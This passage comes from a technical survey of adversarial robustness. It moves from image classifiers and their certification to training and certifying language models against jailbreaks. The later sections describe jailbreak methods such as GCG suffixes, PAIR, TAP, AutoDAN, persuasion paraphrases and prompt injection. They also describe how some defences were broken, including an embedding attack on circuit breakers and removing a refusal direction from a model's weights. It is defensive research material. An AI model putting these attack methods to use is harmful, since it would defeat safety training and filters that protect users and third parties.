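|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.21% | 94.35% | 94.07% | 93.39% | 93.07% |
| Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | 71.22% | 71.31% | 71.06% | 70.98% | 70.69% |

Raising the weight above 3 reduced accuracy without improving robustness. Raising it from 2 to 3 improved robustness by only 0.09 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.86 points, so a developer who expects few attacks would probably prefer 2. Earlier work had found 5 to be best for WideResNets, the convolutional networks that have long dominated this benchmark.

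### More data and larger networks

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that robust training needs more examples than ordinary training. They proved that, in a simple model of data, robust accuracy can require many more examples than ordinary accuracy, whatever the training algorithm or type of network. Their experiments on standard image datasets showed a similar gap. The need for more data also helps explain robust overfitting, because a network with too few examples can learn to resist attacks on those examples without learning to resist attacks in general.

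CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so researchers looked for more. The new pictures don't need to come with labels. The second term of TRADES compares the network's outputs with each other and doesn't use the true label. For the first term, the trainer can use an ordinarily trained network to label the new pictures, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes.

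Most leading methods now use pictures made by diffusion models, the kind of system behind many image generators. Wu and colleagues trained the same vision transformer with different shares of synthetic pictures, drawn from a pool of 50 million, and tested it with 40-step PGD:

| Share of synthetic pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
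| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Synthetic data raised robust accuracy by up to 17 points and clean accuracy by about as much. Vision transformers need a lot of data even in ordinary training, so some of this gain probably has nothing to do with robustness. Even so, synthetic data had a much larger effect than any choice of β.

With this much data, robust overfitting also becomes less of a problem. Wu and colleagues did not stop training early and used the last version of each network. Training their smaller transformer three times as long raised its robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.52%, while switching to one with more than three times as many parameters raised it to 72.17%. Training the larger transformer for five times the original length brought its robust accuracy to about 75%.

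### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that the loss of clean accuracy may be unavoidable. They proved that it is unavoidable on a toy dataset in which one feature predicts the label fairly well and many others each predict it only weakly.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. Suppose there are also 10,000 faint features, which average 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, with random noise of size 1. Adding up the faint features gives the right label 99.9% of the time, because most of the noise cancels out. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can reverse the average of each faint feature, and the same classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is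 right 90% of the time with or without an attack, because so small a shift can't turn −1 into +1. When there is no attack, this robust classifier is almost ten points less accurate than the first, and better training can't close the gap.

Tsipras and colleagues see the same thing in real networks. They think these networks learn different features when trained against attacks. They also report a benefit in that the features of robust networks tend to match what people notice in a picture.

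*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the attack in the toy example does not produce proper adversarial examples. Once the attacker has reversed the faint features, the altered input is far more likely to belong to the other class under the distribution that generates the data, so a classifier that changes its answer may not have made a mistake.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) gives a different reply, based on real image datasets. In their test sets, no two images from different classes are close enough for a small change to turn one into the other. A classifier could therefore be both accurate and robust on these tests, and the paper concludes that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. This argument doesn't show how to train such a classifier.

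Present methods make classifiers less accurate on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the robust models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The 98 models in the main CIFAR-10 category were on average 7.59 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture, and 12.01 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-100, the average gap to matched architectures was 17.47 points. Many of the matches are approximate, but the gap was similar for the CIFAR-10 models with an exact match, at 7.92 points.

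The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk over time. According to Bunzel, the average clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models rose from 87.14% for those published in 2018 to 91.42% for those published in 2024. Together with the gains from synthetic data, this suggests that much of the early loss on CIFAR-10 came from a shortage of training images rather than a conflict built into the task. The larger gap on CIFAR-100, which has far fewer images per class, fits this explanation.

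### How far scaling can go

If more data and larger networks both help, a developer might hope to solve the problem by adding more of each. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. They fitted formulas to the resulting losses. With synthetic pictures of perfect quality, one of the formulas is

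$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of pictures and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E doesn't. According to this fit, a training run of 10^25 arithmetic operations would reach a loss of 0.53, of which E makes up 0.48.

According to the formulas, the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of training it had received. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third of its size scored about one point higher. Bartoldson and colleagues then used more computation and 300 million different synthetic pictures to reach 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% clean accuracy.

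They also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Matching the robust accuracy they estimate for people would take roughly 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips available at the time. Their best model took a little over 10^21 operations. Extrapolating over nine orders of magnitude is very uncertain, and a better training method would change the result, but it is still a strong argument against relying on scale alone.

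Part of the ceiling may come from the test itself. Bartoldson and colleagues had three people label the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best model got wrong. Assuming these people would have labelled all the other attacked pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid because the object had become unrecognisable or now looked like something else, such as a horse that looked like another animal. Without those 727, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

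The three people were members of the research team, so the exact figures need confirmation. But the result weakens the method's underlying assumption that any image within 8/255 of a picture of a horse still shows a horse. Attacks on robust networks seem particularly likely to violate this assumption, because the changes that fool such networks are often meaningful to people too.

### The current record

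The model by Bartoldson and colleagues is still first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists it as first. The second-place model, MeanSparse, adds an operation to the same trained network. It scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but a stronger attack lowered its score to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks models by their lowest known score. Bunzel uses the higher score and calls MeanSparse the most robust model.

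Wu and colleagues report a better result than either. Their largest transformer reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. The model isn't on the leaderboard, so it has not had the same public scrutiny, and its lead of 1.26 points is smaller than the drop in MeanSparse's accuracy under a stronger attack.

Progress on this benchmark has slowed. The best robust accuracy on RobustBench rose from 44% for the 2017 method to 71% for a model published in 2023, and has risen by less than three points since. Bunzel notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The best known robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 is lower, at 42.66% on RobustBench and 44.07% in the paper by Wu and colleagues.

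Increasing scale has recently helped more on ImageNet, a much larger collection of higher-resolution photographs. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports training a very large vision transformer on DataComp-1B, a dataset of about a billion web images, and beating the previous record for robustness to small pixel changes by 11.4 points.

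## Proving that a model resists every attack within a bound

The robust accuracies on RobustBench are based on attacks that failed, so a stronger attack can still lower them, as happened to MeanSparse. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that still classified a picture of a handwritten eight correctly after an attack using 200 steps of PGD and ten random restarts. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same limit that made the network classify the picture as a two.

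A certificate is a proof that no change allowed by the uncertainty set alters the model's answer on a given input. An attack gives only a lower limit on the worst-case loss, whereas a certificate gives an upper limit. If the correct label still scores highest at that limit, no attack within the set can succeed. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds.

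Proving robustness exactly is NP-hard for neural networks, so verification programs either risk running for an impractically long time or use approximations that can fail to prove a network robust when it is. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 that kept 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack with a bound of 2/255. A leading verifier, given up to 1,000 seconds per picture, could not prove robustness on any of the first ten. The network may well be robust on most of those pictures, but adversarial training does not make that easy to prove.

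### Carrying an interval through a network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to get an upper limit. It works forward through the network one layer at a time, replacing each number with an interval that must contain it.

Take a small network that reads two numbers, 0.6 and 0.4, and suppose an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. The hidden layer computes their sum and their difference and passes both through a ReLU. The output is the sum minus the difference minus 0.5, and a positive score means "yes". For each layer, IBP tracks the middle μ and the half-width r of every interval:

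$$\mu_k = W\mu_{k-1} + b, \qquad r_k = |W|\,r_{k-1}$$

Here W is the matrix of the layer's weights and b is the vector of its constants. The half-width depends on the absolute values of the weights, as did the attacker's gain on the linear classifier.

| Quantity | Middle | Half-width | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Difference | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 to 0.4 |
| Score, according to IBP | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 to 0.7 |
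| Score, true range | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

The ReLU changes nothing here, since neither hidden interval goes below zero. The IBP interval for the score includes negative numbers, so it doesn't prove that the answer stays "yes". But the answer can't change, because the sum minus the difference is twice the second input, which stays positive. IBP gets its lowest score by combining the smallest sum with the largest difference, even though the smallest sum requires the first input to be 0.5 and the largest difference requires it to be 0.7. It doesn't track that both depend on the same input. In this network it can prove robustness only to changes below 0.075, half the true limit of 0.15. Each added layer can widen the intervals further in the same way, so the bounds loosen with depth.

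### Training against the bound

A network that computed twice the second input directly would get an exact interval, so training can tighten the bounds by moving the network towards weights that don't rely on such cancellation. Gowal and colleagues computed a loss with the correct label at the lowest score IBP allows and every other label at its highest. They began with ordinary training, then gradually increased the attacker's budget and the weight on this worst-case loss. Computing the bound takes about as long as two forward passes.

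The bounds became surprisingly tight. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP alone gave an upper bound of 68.44% on the trained network's error rate under attack, and a much slower solver lowered that bound only to 67.96%.

According to Melis and colleagues, training on tighter bounds than IBP's consistently gives worse results, possibly because the loss becomes harder to optimise. Recent methods therefore combine IBP with adversarial training and leave the tight bounds to the verifier afterwards. In their own method, a student network learns to give attacked pictures the same probabilities that an adversarially trained teacher gives the originals, while a second term in the loss keeps the IBP bounds tight. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the two networks compare as follows:

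| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0% |
| Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |

The student is less accurate than its teacher, but the verifier can prove nearly all of the robustness that AutoAttack leaves standing.

Certification reduces accuracy much more at larger bounds. At 8/255, the student has a certified accuracy of 35.84% and a clean accuracy of 53.69%, almost 20 points below its teacher's. Well-tuned IBP training alone reaches a certified accuracy of 35.28%, so years of later refinements have added about half a point at this bound. SortNet, whose design limits how fast its outputs can change, reaches 40.39%. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also describes networks of this type as the clear leaders at 8/255.

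These figures are well below the 73.71% accuracy that the best model on RobustBench keeps under attack, partly because of network size. Melis and colleagues used a seven-layer network, and even the adversarially trained teacher reached only 41.99% under AutoAttack. The main obstacle is that nobody knows how to verify the large networks that do best against attacks.

### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a method that works without looking inside the network. It adds random Gaussian noise to each of many copies of a picture, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to this whole procedure, called the smoothed classifier. Its answer changes slowly as the picture changes, because the noisy copies of two similar pictures are much alike.

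The certified distance follows from a short argument, which is simplest with two labels. Let p be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the winning label, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The attacker shifts the picture by δ, whose size is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Cohen and colleagues show that, of all networks with this p, the easiest to fool has a flat boundary between the labels, at right angles to the attacker's shift. The boundary must then lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p. After the shift, the winning label's probability is

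$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|/\sigma\big)$$

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations back into a probability. The label keeps its majority while this is above one half, which means while the expression in the large brackets is positive. No shift smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can therefore change the answer. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16. With p = 0.9, R falls to 0.64. The same formula holds for more than two labels if all the losing labels count as one rival. It requires nothing of the network except p, so it works for networks of any size or design.

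Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p that holds with 99.9% confidence. If that limit isn't above one half, the procedure abstains.

Sampling puts a ceiling on the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit for p is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. With σ = 0.5, no picture can have a certified radius above 1.91, even if the network gives every possible picture the same label. Reaching 4σ would take about 218,000 unanimous samples and reaching 5σ about 24 million. More noise also raises the ceiling, but it makes the pictures harder to recognise, as the 2019 results on ImageNet show:

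| Radius | Noise σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. Predicting its label without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays inside the radius can't change the majority label, but can make the vote close enough that the classifier often abstains when predicting this way.

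### Recent results on ImageNet

Smoothing methods have improved since 2019. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% certified accuracy at radius 1.5, but compares this only with baselines selected for the paper. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) finds that methods using diffusion models still have the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet, but take 9 to 12 times as long to run as the method it proposes.

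Other researchers build networks with a known Lipschitz constant K, a limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. If a two-label classifier's score is m away from zero, no change to the input smaller than m/K can change its answer. This proof is exact and needs no sampling. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled such a network to two billion parameters and certified 22.4% of ImageNet pictures at radius 1, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network of this type. Exact certificates on ImageNet are therefore still well below the 37% that smoothing reached at that radius in 2019. On CIFAR-10, a smaller version of LipNeXt certified 81.7% of pictures at radius 36/255, or about 0.14.

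None of these radii is large compared with the changes allowed on CIFAR-10. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has 150,528 pixel values, and changing each by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 shift of 12.2, about ten times the radius in the worked example. An adversarial patch can produce an even larger shift and needs its own proof. *CertMask* (2025) provides one for square patches covering up to 3% of a picture.

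### Certificates for language models

Proofs about text also need a set of allowed changes, which researchers have mostly defined by limiting how many tokens or characters the attacker can add or alter. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who adds up to d tokens to a harmful prompt to get it past a safety filter. Its defence, erase-and-check, removes tokens from the incoming prompt, runs the filter on every shortened version and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker added no more than d tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original harmful prompt. Erase-and-check therefore rejects the altered prompt whenever the filter would flag the original.

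The certified accuracy is the filter's accuracy on plain harmful prompts, which was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small classifier trained for the task. The number of checks depends on where the attacker can add tokens. Defending a 30-token prompt against six added tokens takes six checks besides the prompt itself if the attacker can only add them at the end, but 768,211 if the attacker can insert them anywhere. With the small classifier, Kumar and colleagues measured an average of 0.32 seconds per prompt when defending against two tokens inserted anywhere, and 28 seconds for six. More checks also make the filter more likely to flag a harmless prompt by mistake.

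The proof doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the request, for instance by presenting it as research for a spy thriller, because deleting tokens may never recover a prompt the filter recognises. It also doesn't stop anyone from making a harmless prompt look harmful. Kumar and colleagues consider that attack pointless, since users don't want their own requests rejected. But an outsider writing to somebody else's email agent might well want a rejection, because it would stop the user's task.

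SmoothLLM, by Robey, Wong, Hassani and Pappas, adapts smoothing to jailbreaks. It randomly alters some characters in several copies of a prompt, runs the model on each and returns a response that agrees with the majority on whether to comply. Its certificate assumes that changing k or more characters of the attacker's text always makes the attack fail. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two seven-billion-parameter models and found that the attack success rate declines gradually as more characters change. In one of their fitted curves for Llama 2, the rate is still 9.7% after ten changes and levels off near 4%.

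One proposal makes a weaker assumption, that the attack succeeds with probability at most ε after k changes, and derives the defence's success rate from it. But ε comes from measuring known attacks, and the proposal assumes an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence. The result is a useful forecast for attacks like those measured, but it lacks a certificate's main advantage, which is covering attacks nobody has tried.

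*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that hides a random selection of the user's tokens from the model, repeats this many times and takes a majority vote on whether to refuse. The system prompt and chat template stay fixed. They report that the method lowered the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama-3 from 84.2% to 1.2%, with 94.1% benign utility. They also claim to prove that the vote withstands any change to a limited number of tokens, but their condition for this is too weak. Suppose a prompt has four tokens and the model sees two at a time, which gives six possible selections. If the vote is four to two, their condition certifies it against a change to one token. But each token appears in three of the six selections, so changing one could flip three votes and make the result one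 to five. Until someone corrects the condition, the low attack success rate is evidence only about the attacks that were tested.

The proof behind erase-and-check is valid, so Rando and colleagues go slightly too far in judging that nobody can formally quantify the security of any defence for language models. But the proof covers only a filter, and only attacks that add a handful of tokens. It doesn't help when an attacker writes an entire email to an agent. In that case, developers can get firmer guarantees by restricting what the agent can do.

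### When the certified answer is wrong

A certificate proves that an answer stays the same, which helps only if the answer is right. If a smoothed classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies of a cat as "dog", the formula certifies "dog" with the same radius of 1.16. Certified accuracy excludes such cases because testers know the correct labels, but someone using the classifier on a new picture has no correct label to check against. The LipNeXt model with the best result at radius 1 mislabels 59% of unaltered ImageNet pictures, and a large radius on one of those would only guarantee that the wrong label survives larger changes to the picture.

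The correct answer can also change inside the allowed set, as it did in some of the attacked pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid. A classifier certified at 8/255 would have to give all of those pictures their original labels. With erase-and-check, the mistakes come from the filter. Llama 2 failed to flag about 8% of the harmful prompts even without added tokens, so the proof doesn't cover those prompts.

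## Training language models against jailbreaks

No one has yet proven that a language model can resist a user who rewrites a forbidden request from scratch, so developers train models on jailbreaks and measure how often jailbreaks still work afterwards. The training loop has the same overall structure as for image models, but almost every part of it has to be adapted.

### Why the image method needs changes

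Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can, so an attacker can't follow the gradient in small steps and has to try out replacements. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request and keeps swapping them to make a chosen harmful answer more likely. It uses the gradient to shortlist swaps, then runs the model on hundreds of candidates to find the best one. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) report in *HarmBench* that GCG takes 20 minutes on an A100 chip to attack a seven-billion-parameter model once, so 10,000 attacks would take one chip 139 days.

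A jailbreak is a targeted attack, since it has to produce a particular kind of answer. Trainers usually pick a specific harmful answer for each request and use the attack to make that answer more probable. They also pick the response the model should give instead, typically a fixed refusal.

These fixed texts are enough for training, but testing requires someone or something to decide whether a response is harmful. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks and defences (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), counts a jailbreak as successful if a judge decides that the response fulfils the intent of the original harmful request. The judge doesn't see the reworded request, because the rewording may hide that intent.

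Mazeika and colleagues found that many judges used in earlier work were unreliable when tested on responses that began with a refusal and then complied, and on harmless paragraphs picked at random. To avoid making incompetent models look safe, they trained a judge that counts a clear attempt to comply as a successful attack, even if the model does the task badly, for example by writing malicious code with a bug in it. They also found that changing only the length of the responses could shift the ASR by up to 30%, so figures from different papers are hard to compare.

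### Searching for attacks in text

Mazeika and colleagues made GCG fast enough for training by not starting each search from scratch. Their method, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), keeps a pool of 180 attacks and improves them as the model changes:

1. Draw eight attacks from the pool.
2. Improve each one with five GCG steps against the current model.
3. Take a training step that makes a fixed refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely, while also training on ordinary conversations.
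4. After every 50 training steps, reset 20% of the pool so that the attacks stay varied.

Training a seven-billion-parameter model with R2D2 for 500 steps took 16 hours on eight A100s. GCG then succeeded against the model in 5.9% of cases, compared with 30.2% against Llama 2 13B Chat, the next most robust model. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, and a comparable model without R2D2 scored 6.5.

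R2D2 helped less against attacks that don't resemble GCG. These include PAIR and TAP, in which a second language model writes a jailbreak in ordinary prose and revises it based on the target model's response. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need to include several kinds of attack.

### Attacking the embeddings

Before a language model does anything else with a token, it converts it into a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so an attack on them can follow the gradient much as PGD does with pixels. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, built a method called continuous adversarial training (CAT) on this. For each harmful request, it takes ten gradient steps to find the shift in the embeddings, within a small radius around each token, that makes the harmful answer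 most likely. It then lowers this loss:

$$-\log p_\theta(r\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\log p_\theta(h\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log p_\theta(v\mid u)$$

Here x is the harmful request, δ is the shift, r is a refusal and h is the harmful answer. The first term falls as the refusal becomes more likely, and the second falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely. In the third, u is an ordinary request and v is a good answer to it. Mazeika and colleagues had found that a model trained without such a term can learn to refuse everything.

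The second term has no lower limit. Cutting the harmful answer's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the loss by 6.9, although the answer was already very unlikely. Xhonneux and colleagues found that models stopped answering harmless requests when training drove this term very low, so they almost entirely removed the incentive to lower it further once it passed a threshold. They also trained on seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

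The shifted embeddings usually don't correspond to any tokens, so nobody could type such an attack. The allowed shifts also don't include the attacks people do type, since a GCG suffix adds tokens and a paraphrase replaces them. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether CAT protects against real jailbreaks.

CAT protects against some attacks much better than others. On Mistral-7B, an open model, it reduced the attack success rate of GCG from 87.5% to 17.5%. The success rate of AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks by mutation and selection, fell from 65% to zero, but PAIR's fell only from 90% to 77.5%. Mistral's MT-Bench score also fell, from 6.74 to 5.81.

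Xhonneux and colleagues also tested CAPO, a variant that needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the probabilities of the refusal and the harmful answer with those in the original model, which stops the trained model from drifting too far. On the small model Phi-3-Mini, CAPO reduced the ASRs of GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR to zero, but an attack that fills the prompt with 64 examples of compliance still worked on 17.5% of requests.

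The gains come from the attacks used in training rather than from the extra training itself. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained another small model, Gemma, with CAPO's loss but no attacks, the success rate of GCG attacks fell by only 2.5 percentage points, compared with 62.5 when training included a single attack step. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen the same contrast on images.

All the trained models still failed when Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on the radius. This failure matters mainly for models whose weights are public, because an attacker must control the model to change its embeddings directly.

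### Combining the two

*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) applies the embedding attack on top of a jailbreak written in text. In half of the training batches, it rewords the harmful requests with PAP, which uses 40 persuasion strategies such as appeals to authority, and then shifts the embeddings of the reworded requests. In the other half, it shifts the embeddings of the original requests. The search therefore covers a region around each paraphrase as well as the region around the original, while CAT covers only the region around the original.

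Dékány and colleagues compared the methods on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, using 40 harmful requests from HarmBench. The any-attack column gives the share of these requests for which at least one attempted attack succeeded. The harmless requests come from XSTest, a set of 250 prompts meant to reveal over-refusal.

| Training | ASR, GCG | ASR, PAP | ASR, any attack | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench (of 100) | Cost of training |
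|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 87.5% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 61.4 | – |
| R2D2 | 0.0% | 65.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% | 50.2 | $192 |
| CAT | 12.5% | 25.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% | 53.7 | $20 |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% | 54.3 | $11 |
| MixAT with GCG | 2.5% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 56.4% | 54.6 | $80 |

R2D2 and CAT look strong against GCG, but at least one attack still works on about seven requests in ten. MixAT was trained on PAP attacks, so its resistance to PAP is expected. PAIR and TAP, which were not used in training, also failed on all 40 requests. Adding some GCG attacks to the training fixed most of the remaining weakness, though it cost about seven times as much and increased over-refusal. With only 40 requests, each one changes the attack success rate (ASR) by 2.5 percentage points, so small differences mean little.

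MixAT worked less well on Llama-3-8B. After training, at least one attack succeeded on 25% of requests, and the share of harmless requests answered fell from 98% to 40%. On Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model in the study, at least one attack succeeded on 7.5% of requests after MixAT, and the model answered 47.2% of harmless requests.

Updating the attacks as the model trains also matters. When Dékány and colleagues instead generated all of them in advance against the original Llama-3-8B, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded rose from 25% to 52.5%. Training changes which attacks work, so a fixed set soon stops being the worst case.

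In the table, R2D2 costs about ten times as many dollars as CAT. Xhonneux and colleagues calculated a much larger difference in computation, with their methods needing at least 299 times less than R2D2. They counted passes through the model and assumed that R2D2 trains for 2,000 steps with 32 attacks each, whereas Mazeika and colleagues report 500 steps with eight.

ASRs also vary between papers, even for the same model. Xhonneux and colleagues report a 60% success rate for PAIR against the public R2D2 model in their results table but 40% in their text, and Dékány and colleagues measured 7.5%. The two groups used slightly different sets of 40 requests, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. It is therefore much safer to compare ASRs within one table than across papers.

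### How long the training attacks must be

GCG becomes more effective with longer suffixes, but also slower. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that a trainer can get away with short ones. To resist suffixes of length M, it is enough to train on suffixes whose length is of the order of √M. Their bound on the model's error under attack depends on

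$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

where the two lengths are those of the suffixes in testing and in training. Doubling the training length therefore keeps the ratio the same against attacks four times as long. "Of the order of" hides a constant, so the result doesn't tell a trainer that ten tokens are enough to defend against 100.

The proof covers a much simpler system than a chatbot. The model is a single-layer transformer without the usual non-linear step in its attention. Its "prompt" is a list of worked examples from a linear regression problem, each an input with its correct answer, followed by a question. The attacker adds M more examples to the list and can shift each of their inputs by a limited distance, which represents the limited choice of tokens in a real suffix.

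Fu and colleagues then trained five real language models against GCG with suffixes of various lengths. The attack success rate tended to rise with the ratio, as the theory predicts. In every experiment, training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30%. Trainers can therefore defend against long suffixes with less work by training on short ones, but a 30% reduction can leave many attacks successful, and neither the proof nor the experiments cover paraphrases.

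Theory for the same kind of simplified transformer also suggests why training on shifted embeddings helps against typed attacks. The bound on the model's error under attack shrinks as the radius of the training shifts grows. It also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how far the embeddings spread in different directions. In experiments on real models, adding a penalty based on these values to CAT improved the balance between robustness and utility. On Gemma, however, Xhonneux and colleagues found that larger shifts made the model more robust but less useful.

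### Training the internal states

R2D2, CAT and MixAT all train the model to give certain words as its answer. A different group of methods trains the activations, the numbers that a model's layers compute on the way to an answer. (Latent adversarial training also works inside the model, but it makes the attack there.)

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes a method called representation rerouting. The developers collect harmful text and train the model until its activations on that text are at right angles to those of the original model, so it can no longer use the original activations to continue a harmful answer. A second part of the training keeps the activations on ordinary text and on refusals close to the original. When the developers left refusals out of this part, the model became more robust but less capable.

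The trainer doesn't need to search for jailbreaks, because the change depends on the harmful content, not the prompt that led to it. The developers checked this by writing the start of a harmful answer for the model. The activations diverged from the original model's as intended, and often became much larger. The approach looked very promising in 2024, but *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) soon showed that an improved attack on the embeddings broke these models.

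Circuit breakers push harmful activations away from where they were. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead pulls the activations on a jailbreak towards those on the plain request. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, applied it to models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The loss is

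$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\|h_\theta(\text{jailbreak})_{\ell,t}-h_0(\text{plain request})_{\ell,t}\big\|^2$$

where h is the activation at layer ℓ and token t. The subscript θ marks the model in training and 0 a frozen copy of the original. The two prompts may share no words, so the sum covers only the tokens that end both of them, usually about six, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reply. If the activations match there, the model should treat the jailbreak as it treats the plain request. The method therefore relies on the original model refusing when someone asks it plainly.

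Shah and colleagues compared ACT with a related method, BCT, which trains the model to reproduce the original model's whole response to the plain request, including its reasoning. That response can be thousands of tokens long. They trained five reasoning models with each method, using about 100 pairs of jailbreaks and plain requests per model. ACT reduced the attack success rate of fixed jailbreaks to 4% or less on four of the five models.

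They then used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each defended model. The attacker, also a language model, wrote a jailbreak, received a score for how harmful the response was, and learned from that score. It could also see its earlier attempts. It succeeded nearly every time against the undefended models. Against ACT, its attack success rate was close to zero on three of the five models, while BCT was a much less reliable defence.

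Shah and colleagues also used both methods against prompt injection in single messages, where the plain version is the same prompt without the planted instruction. With fixed attack templates from one benchmark, the attack success rate on GPT-OSS-20B was 4.4% for BCT and 29.6% for ACT. Against attackers trained on the defended models, it was 57.4% for BCT and 37.0% for ACT. A developer who used only the fixed templates could therefore have been misled about which method was more robust. On Gemma-4-E4B, neither method withstood the trained attacker.

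One experiment suggests why ACT holds up better. Shah and colleagues replaced the defended models' reasoning with reasoning that concluded in favour of complying, taken from the undefended model. The BCT models often followed it and gave the harmful answer, whereas the ACT models still refused. With ACT, whether the model refuses seems to be determined before the reasoning starts.

Most of ACT's effect appears to lie along a single direction in the activations. Adding that direction to the original Qwen3-8B made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the defended model made that model comply with them again. Anyone with the weights could presumably remove the defence this way. Shah and colleagues did not test attackers who can compute gradients on the model, and they say such attackers may succeed.

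### Training a separate guard

Xu and colleagues point out that developers who train the model itself to resist jailbreaks must repeat the training for every model. A separate guard can protect several models, but it usually adds to the cost of every query.

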